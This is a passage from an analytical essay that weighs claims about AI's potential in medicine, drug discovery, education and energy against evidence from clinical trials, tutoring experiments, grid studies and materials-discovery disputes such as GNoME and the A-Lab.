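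He also suggests that people could live to 150. AI for Less Suffering quotes his reasoning that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". This argument is weak because much of the earlier gain came from preventing childhood deaths, and little more can be gained that way where few children die. Medicine would have to slow ageing for people to live to 150.

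The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast begin only once powerful AI exists. In a later essay, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that could be one to two years away or considerably further. Results from today's systems can't refute the forecast, but they show which parts of medicine improve with better reasoning. Diagnosis mostly applies what doctors already know, while developing a new kind of drug usually requires new discoveries.

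### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, software that makes LLMs work like a panel of doctors who challenge one another before agreeing on a diagnosis. The system starts with only the patient's first complaint. It lists possible diagnoses, asks questions, orders tests at an estimated price and stops when it judges that it has enough information. A second AI agent looks up the answers in an existing case record, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which described the first version, calls this agent the Gatekeeper.

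IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The tests that MAI-DxO ordered would also have cost half to a third as much as the doctors' tests.

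Most of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. With a short prompt and no panel, GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases at an estimated cost of $8,400 each. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that the panel added about four points and saved about $3,000 a case, but made almost no difference on the emergency cases. The panel helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Diagnostic skill therefore seems to come with general improvements in LLMs, without much engineering specific to medicine.

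The doctors' 36% is lower than a good hospital would achieve, because they were generalists working alone and hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. This matters less for the emergency cases, which are closer to generalists' normal work.

The simulation also leaves out several of the hardest parts of diagnosis. The Gatekeeper answers from a tidy record, but real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and mention an important symptom only as they are leaving. A record also mentions a heart murmur only if someone thought to listen for it. Every case involved somebody who was seriously ill, whereas most people who visit a family doctor are not. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, and a system flags everyone who has it and 1% of everyone else, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A test made up of sick people would reveal almost none of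 them.

### Real records and real patients

Another *Science* paper, from April 2026, used real emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced physicians when given only the information available to them at the time. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs got worse after treatment, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model correctly suggested that a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, might be the cause. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

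The same hospital has tried a Google system called AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed patients by text up to five days before an appointment. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Among the 98 patients in the final analysis, the supervisors flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

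AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Reviewers who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated them about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because AMIE could not examine patients or read their full medical records, while the doctors could read AMIE's interview before seeing the patient. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether anyone's health improved.

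### Better notes and better health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to test that directly, which covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without GPT-4o. The model read their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem.

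Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show a benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because failures are so rare.

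The tool clearly helped in some cases. One officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until an alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard signs of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. The AI costs about four cents a patient. At the trial's central estimate of five failures prevented per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure costs about $8 in computing.

Independent doctors also judged that officers with AI wrote more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

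*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, gives a reason to be careful with such ratings. Health workers wrote a care plan for a patient, read an LLM's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Nor did the health workers' revisions make them any better at ordering tests for the conditions that laboratory work later confirmed.

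An LLM can make a plan fit the written notes better, but it can't account for a symptom that nobody wrote down. Missing symptoms were only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

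Experts rated 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, but the Kenyan officers followed it fully in only about 20% of cases. A better model would help in Nigeria, where the advice was often poor, but would help less in Kenya unless the officers trusted it more.

### People working with AI

Doctors in richer countries have also had trouble using good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where 77.5% of answers were correct with an LLM and 32.4% without. A likely explanation is that students had less reason to overrule the LLM.

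The public did worst of all. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong. Three LLMs given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same LLMs did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

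These were old models, and newer ones probably ask better questions. AMIE's results suggest that it helps when the AI leads the interview instead of waiting for the patient to volunteer everything. But when Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the users, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted where real users would fail. That is a direct reason to doubt that MAI-DxO would score 80% with patients in an emergency department.

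The strongest evidence that AI improves care comes from narrow AI that reads images. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths. In colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In one non-randomised study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had become used to such a tool.

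Screening suits AI because the image contains the information needed and the doctor has one well-defined thing to look for. The gains did not require AGI, and hospitals could get much more of them from existing systems.

### From a target to an approved drug

A better diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists. Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) gives widely used estimates of what happens after a company has chosen a target.

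| Step | Years | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% |
| Pick out the promising ones | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improve their strength, safety and absorption | 2 | 85% |
| Test the best one in cells and animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 trial: safety and dose in a small group | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 trial: first evidence that it works in patients | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 trial: confirmation in a large group | 2.5 | 70% |
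| Review by the regulator | 1.5 | 91% |

The steps take 13.5 years in total, including eight for trials and review. Multiplying the last four pass rates gives about 12%, so about seven in eight drugs that enter trials never reach patients. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is often the first real test of whether the target matters in people.

AI has mostly shortened the early steps of drug development. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and a drug has to fit that shape. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments could, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. A predicted shape helps chemists look for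 a molecule that fits, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help patients.

Other models design the molecules. One proposes structures, and others estimate how tightly each will bind, how toxic it may be and how hard it will be to make. Chemists make and test the most promising ones, then feed the results back into the models.

### Rentosertib and the record so far

The best-known result of this approach is rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and design the molecule. Insilico took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with 4.5 years in the table.

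In the phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were usually manageable, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest single daily dose and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on placebo.

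That is encouraging, because the disease normally only gets worse. But a rough calculation from the two groups' confidence intervals can't rule out a difference of zero, and the best of three dosing schedules tends to look good partly by luck. The two main trials of nintedanib, an older drug for the disease, followed 1,066 patients for a year. By the end of 2025, no trial of that kind had reported results for rentosertib.

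Other candidates have had mixed results. In 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped REC-994, its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after early signs of benefit faded. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, which came from a programme that relied heavily on computational design, had succeeded in phase 3 trials for psoriasis. Software had helped find a good molecule, but its target was already well established, since in 2022 regulators had approved another drug that acts on it.

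In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted trial outcomes up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, or 88%, well above the historical average. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, which is about the historical average. Because only ten drugs had completed phase 2, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. So far, the data suggest that AI produces better-tolerated molecules, but they don't show that it chooses better targets.

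### Faster design or fewer failures

Suppose a company's drugs take ten years each, four before trials and six in trials and review. Ten candidates enter trials each year and 90% fail. The number of approvals is then

approvals per year = candidates entering trials per year × share that succeed

| Change | Years per drug | Candidates per year | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 |
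| Preclinical time halved, same trial capacity | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Preclinical time halved, trial capacity doubled | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Failure rate halved, from 90% to 45% | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

Halving the preclinical time would bring each new drug to patients two years sooner. It would also let the same scientists produce twice as many candidates, but this would raise the number of approvals only if someone paid for the extra trials and found enough patients. Halving the failure rate would give 5.5 times as many approvals. There would still be more phase 3 trials, because more candidates would pass phase 2.

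Halving the failure rate is also much harder, but cutting it from 90% to 80% would match the third row without any extra candidates. Reducing failures therefore matters more than speeding up design, and the evidence that AI can help is weakest there.

### Can AI choose better targets?

Many biologists doubt that intelligence alone could greatly reduce drug failures, because researchers have measured too little of biology to predict a drug's effects by reasoning. A drug can cure mice and do nothing for people, and even unlimited reasoning about the mouse data might not predict that. AlphaFold depended on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Nobody has comparable data on what happens to patients when a drug blocks each of their proteins.

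Genetics provides a partial substitute. Some people are born with a variant that weakens a particular protein, and their health gives some indication of what a drug against that protein would do. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Choosing better targets can therefore make a large difference, and AI could search for genetic evidence across far more genes and health records than people can read. It could also design experiments where that evidence is missing, although someone would still have to run them.

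Amodei argues that great discoveries in biology often come from a small number of researchers, sometimes the same people repeatedly. This suggests that skill matters as well as luck and data, and that millions of very skilled AI researchers would make more discoveries. He is probably right about discoveries, but a drug also has to get through trials before it is approved.

### Can trials go faster?

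Amodei's answer is that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb for the size of a trial is

patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread of results / effect of the drug)²

The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points and a drug lowers it by 2.5, a trial needs about 256 people in each group. Doubling the effect cuts the number needed to a quarter, so a trial of a drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 points needs about 64 per group. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine went from its first human trials to emergency authorisation in about eight months in 2020, helped by a large effect, overlapping trial phases and a fast-spreading disease.

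Surrogate measures, which are early signs that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, can also save time. For example, an HIV trial can measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see how long they survive. AI might find new surrogates in scans or blood samples, but relying on a misleading one can kill patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo. Researchers can only confirm a new surrogate by following people until the real outcome occurs, so the first drugs to rely on it may not arrive much sooner.

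Simulation could reduce the number of patients that clinical trials need. A model trained on past patients predicts how each volunteer would have done on a placebo, so fewer volunteers have to receive one. This works best for diseases with good records. The model can't predict a side effect that no earlier drug has caused.

A tenfold increase in new drugs is possible in theory. In the example, a company that doubled its candidates and halved its failure rate would get 11 approvals a year instead of one. But even if AI designed the drugs instantly, the first would reach patients six years later, more than halfway through Amodei's ten years. His schedule is much more plausible for knowledge of biology than for treatments. Among treatments, it is more plausible for a vaccine that works within weeks than for a pill meant to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds. Without a surrogate measure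 that doctors could trust, a trial of that pill might have to run for a decade or more.

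## What AI could do for education

Researchers hope AI could give every learner a patient, expert tutor at almost no cost. They have run many randomised trials of AI in education since 2023. Testing a way of teaching takes far less time than testing a dementia drug, because students can sit an exam as soon as the lessons end.

Much of the hope for AI in education goes back to *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984). Two doctoral students at the University of Chicago had compared ordinary classes of about 30, classes of the same size with regular tests and help to correct mistakes, and tutoring for one to three students at a time. After three weeks, the average tutored student scored two standard deviations, or "two sigma", above the average student in an ordinary class.

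If exam scores average 60 with a spread, or standard deviation (SD), of 15, a gain of two SDs is 30 marks. That would usually lift an average student above about 98% of the class. A gain of 0.3 SD is 4.5 marks, which would usually lift the same student above about 62%.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* points out that nobody has replicated Bloom's two-sigma result and that it "wasn't just tutoring". The tutored students also got regular tests and corrections, which raised scores by about one SD even in full-sized classes. A test written for a three-week unit also tends to show larger gains than a broad end-of-year exam.

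An effect of 0.3 SD is still large for education, where the median effect across 747 randomised trials is 0.10. But intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year. An AI that achieved the same 0.3 SD for a few dollars would be a major advance, though far short of two sigma.

### Early trials

The best-known warning about AI in education is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), which describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better on the practice problems and about the same on the exam.

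A trial at Harvard had more encouraging results. Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students solve problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. On tests taken straight after each lesson, students showed about twice the learning gain with the AI tutor. KQED reports that the tutor had Kestin's own feedback notes and instructions to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The class was a demanding comparison, but the lessons were short and the trial tested only immediate learning.

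In Nigeria, a World Bank programme offered secondary students six weeks of after-school English practice with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers. Among the 759 students in the analysis, those in the programme gained 0.24 standard deviations in English and 0.21 on the school's regular exam. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

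Tutor CoPilot instead suggested to human tutors what they might say next. In a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, it raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points. The pupils of the least experienced tutors gained the most. According to a Stanford review described in Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026), AI tools built for human tutors have the strongest results so far.

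### Trials with newer models

In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) compared 13 AI tutors with expert human tutors. The 2,383 participants, mostly university students, took a practice test for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. Each then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help.

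AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, or nearly two more correct answers out of 27. The AI tutors' average was 0.6 points below the human tutors', close enough to count as equivalent by the study's standard. The result for the verbal section alone was inconclusive. An hour of tutoring cost about 7 cents with the cheapest model, compared with a typical $75 with a human tutor.

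Northcutt and colleagues calculate that the cheapest model cost 918 times less per point gained than human tutoring, but they count the whole rise between the two tests. Their figure of $4.81 a point for human tutoring implies a rise of 15.6 points for $75, and students who watched the videos must have gained roughly nine points anyway. The study also had no group that practised alone, so practice may explain part of the benefit of tutoring. Still, the study is good evidence that current models can match human tutors for an hour when adults are paid to take part.

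Trials in real courses have had much more varied results.

| Trial | Students | Use of AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in 48 maths classes | Google's Gemini in half of lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 SD on an unaided test |
| 19 universities, 2025–26 | 7,200 in 55 classes | Tools designed by each class's instructor, for a term | +0.26 to +0.32 SD on unaided exams |
| University of Maryland, autumn 2025 | 2,379 | GPT-4o course assistant, for a term | −0.29 to −0.37 SD in final grades |
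| Tennessee, 2024–26 | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years | +0.06 to +0.08 SD over a school year |

Google's own team ran the Sierra Leone trial. The two university trials are harder to reconcile. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). Some built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The class-level estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.51 SD, but it comes from supervised exams.

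At Maryland, by contrast, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that students with access to an AI tutor got lower grades and participated less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

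The instructors' freedom, which Li and colleagues credit for their result, can't fully explain it, because Maryland's instructors also chose the assistant's course materials and could switch it to a tutoring mode. How students used the AI may matter more. About 74% of requests at Maryland were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. In Li and colleagues' trial, most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Final grades usually count coursework too, so some Maryland students may have lost marks for taking part less, even if they learned just as much.

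### Whether the student does the thinking

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate unaided test and 0.21 higher a week later, though the second result was less certain.

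Most of the AI users asked for explanations, and their advantage lasted. Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays at first, but a week later, without AI, they wrote no better than students who had never had it. Only about six students had AI write for them, and they had chosen to use it that way.

Experiments that randomise how students use AI are stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some students towards hints, explanations or their own notes, and in four of them those students scored higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no difference, so a tutor that withholds answers doesn't guarantee learning.

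Contractor and Reyes also offer a mathematical model of the choice students face. A simple version is

knowledge = (1 + t) × reading effort + writing effort

where t is how much AI explanations add to each unit of reading. Suppose a student cares equally about what she learns and how good her essay is, and finds each extra unit of effort harder than the last. If t is 0.5, the effort that suits her best is as follows.

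| | Reading effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

When AI writes the essay, her own work no longer affects its quality, so she reads and writes less. AI explanations would have to double the value of her reading just to bring her knowledge back to 5. She would still hand over the essay once the AI's version was about 70% as good as hers, because of the effort it saves. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a more capable model could improve learning by explaining more clearly or worsen it by making it more tempting to skip the work.

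AI can also coach learners while leaving the work to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the skills measured.

Similar differences appear at work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another study, senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. The doctors who got used to AI and then found fewer growths without it may have lost a skill they already had, while students who rely on AI may never acquire the skills they are studying.

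### Getting students to use a tutor

Khanmigo was designed to coach students instead of giving them answers, and they could open it with one click during their daily maths sessions. Oreopoulos and Low found that the median student still sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The learning gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

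In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises the larger estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That is a fair measure of what the programme might do for students who stay in it, and the programme costs only about $15 per student per year. But the estimate is not evidence that the AI tutor caused the gain.

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a Stanford trial in two school districts in which pupils were meant to use the tutor for an hour a week but averaged two to ten minutes. Having a person there to encourage them added only one to four minutes, and reading scores didn't improve.

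People who study educational software call this the five-percent problem, because only about 5% of students tend to use a program as much as its makers recommend. If the others gain nothing, then

average gain = gain for regular users × share who use it regularly

A tutor that raises regular users' scores by 0.3 standard deviations (SD) would raise the average score by only 0.015 SD if 5% of students used it properly. Doubling the tutor's effect would increase the average gain to 0.03 SD, while getting half of all students to use it properly would increase it to 0.15 SD.

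A maths tutor called Goblins may help pupils learn. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of 6,000 middle schoolers in an Arizona district solved at least two problems a week with it. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, though greater motivation may explain the difference. Teachers chose which problems to assign, and pupils could talk aloud in several languages to a cartoon of their own teacher.

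Speech could matter even more in low- and middle-income countries, where about 70% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text and so would struggle to use a tutor that only writes. Some tutors can run on a phone instead of a computer. Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations in a trial at 11 Ghanaian schools. Pupils used it in two scheduled school sessions a week, so someone still had to set aside the time and provide phones.

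### What AGI could add

No trial has tested a tutor with all the abilities of AGI, so any estimate of its effect is speculation. Clearer explanations alone would probably add little, since cheap models already match human tutors in an hour of exam preparation. An AGI could add more by learning about a student over several years, if it could learn from experience in a way that current models cannot. It might then recognise a misunderstanding from two years earlier without waiting for the student to ask a question.

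Two trials suggest this kind of knowledge helps. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes nearly 800 Taiwanese students who learned programming with the same AI tutor. Those given problems that got easier or harder depending on their progress did better on the final exam than those given a fixed sequence. Angel Chung, who developed the tutor, notes that students often don't know what they don't know, so they can't ask the right questions.

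In Britain, an AI with detailed records of 165 pupils' previous work drafted messages for human tutors to check. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports that these pupils solved 66.2% of new kinds of problem, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutors worked without AI. The trial didn't show how much of the difference came from the records.

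AI's effect on motivation is harder to predict. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that AI tutors might improve as they become more like human tutors. An AGI that noticed boredom and started the conversation itself could be much harder to ignore than Khanmigo. But he and Low suggest that human attention may matter most. A child may work hard partly to avoid disappointing a teacher she likes. It is unclear whether a machine could have the same effect, or whether parents would want it to.

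Evidence on human tutoring suggests that an AGI that matched good human tutors in every respect would produce a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, not two. Larger gains would require teaching methods that people haven't found. An AI could look for them by comparing many versions of a lesson and testing students a week later, but learning which lessons make someone a better scientist or parent would take decades.

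### School when machines can do the work

Economists have two main explanations for why education raises pay. It may teach useful skills, or it may mostly signal to employers that someone is clever and hard-working. Contractor and Reyes point out that students who see university mainly as a signal have more reason to let AI do their coursework. If AGI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, people would also earn less from their skills, so students might have less reason to learn even with better tutors than any before.

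One response is that schools should concentrate on things people value for their own sake, such as music, sport, friendship and understanding the world. People still learn chess even though computers have beaten the best players for decades, so being outperformed by a machine doesn't remove the pleasure of learning. But probably few teenagers would choose to study algebra for its own sake.

Another view is that knowledge becomes more important because people will have to direct AI and judge its work. The result for senior patent lawyers gives this some support. The argument weakens if AI becomes so reliable that human corrections usually make its work worse, as already happens in chess. But voters would still have to decide what they want governments to do with such machines, which they could hardly do well without understanding some history and science. Schools would also still look after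 children while their parents work or rest, and give them a place to learn to get along with one another.

Schools have to plan before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039. If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive when she is seven or eight, while the expert panel's forecast implies only about a 20% chance that its stricter milestone will be met before she leaves school. If schools teach her to read, calculate and reason and AGI comes early, she will have spent time on skills that may earn her little. If they skip those skills and AGI comes late, she could enter adult life unable to do most jobs. The second mistake is much worse, so the possibility of early AGI is a poor reason to stop teaching those skills now.

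## What AI could do for energy

AI could run existing power plants and transmission lines better, find materials for better batteries and other devices, or help make nuclear fusion work. But new plants and lines take years to build, and AI itself uses a lot of electricity.

### Running the grid

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as people use at every moment. Many plants take hours to start, so grid operators forecast the next day's demand, wind and sunshine and decide which plants to run. They look for a schedule that meets demand without overloading any line, at the lowest fuel and start-up cost. With 100 plants and 24 hours, there are 2^2,400 ways to switch the plants on and off. Standard software already finds schedules very close to the cheapest, so there is more room to improve the forecasts.

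More accurate AI forecasts of wind power could let grid operators keep fewer plants on standby, which would save fuel. Suppose an operator expects 4 GW of wind power, with a typical error of 400 MW, and keeps enough plants on standby to cover twice that error, or 800 MW. If AI made the errors 15% smaller, 680 MW would be enough. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), describe a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than the previous industry standard. It has helped the grid use more wind power and waste less.

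AI can also adjust electricity demand. One system controls 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 European buildings and can cut demand by 2 GW, or about 1.3 kW per device, when the grid is under strain. Much of this moves electricity use to another hour without reducing the total. In a 2022 experiment by DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane, however, a learned controller ran the cooling systems of two large buildings with about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controls. If cooling takes 15% of a building's electricity, a 13% saving on cooling reduces the building's total use by about 2%.

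Transmission lines offer a larger gain. A line's capacity depends on how hot it gets, and operators often assume a hot day with little wind. Sensors and AI can estimate how much more the line could safely carry on a cool, windy day. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could make up to 175 GW of extra capacity available on existing lines, and save power plants up to $110 billion a year by 2035. The $110 billion is about $3 for each megawatt-hour of electricity the world is likely to use in 2030. A household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would save roughly $11 if its supplier passed on the whole amount.

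These are estimates of what wide adoption could achieve, and most successes so far are individual projects. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. AGI could supply those skills, but it would not change the way many utilities make money. Regulators often let them earn a fixed return on what they build, so a utility may profit more from a new power line than from software that makes it unnecessary.

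### Predicting crystals and making them

Batteries, solar cells and magnets depend on crystals, in which atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A new crystal is usually worth making only if its atoms won't rearrange into something more stable. Researchers test this by calculating

energy above the hull = energy of the candidate − lowest energy of any mix of known compounds with the same atoms

If the candidate has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom and the best mix has −2.05, the difference is 0.05, and the candidate will tend to break down into the mix. If the difference is zero or below, the candidate should be stable. The quantum calculations behind these energies are slow, so a neural network trained on earlier calculations first picks out the most promising candidates.

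Google DeepMind used this method in GNoME, which it described in *Nature* in November 2023. The system created candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and by trying random arrangements. It then checked the best ones with quantum calculations and trained again on the results. It found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. About 380,000 of these were also stable compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

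In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that would rule out most uses. A stable crystal may also be useless in a battery, where a material has to let ions move through it, survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make. The 2.2 million figure doesn't measure any of these properties.

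A second dispute concerns the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley whose robots mix powders, heat them and identify the product with X-rays. Its creators reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions gave every element a fixed position in the crystal, but similar atoms often swap places at random in practice, and about two-thirds of the products were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critics have the better case on whether the materials were new, although robots that work through recipes day and night are still useful.

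The problem came up again in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals with a requested property. Researchers requested a material with a certain stiffness, made one of the suggestions and measured its stiffness as within 20% of the target. Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist, then pointed out that the compound matched one first reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

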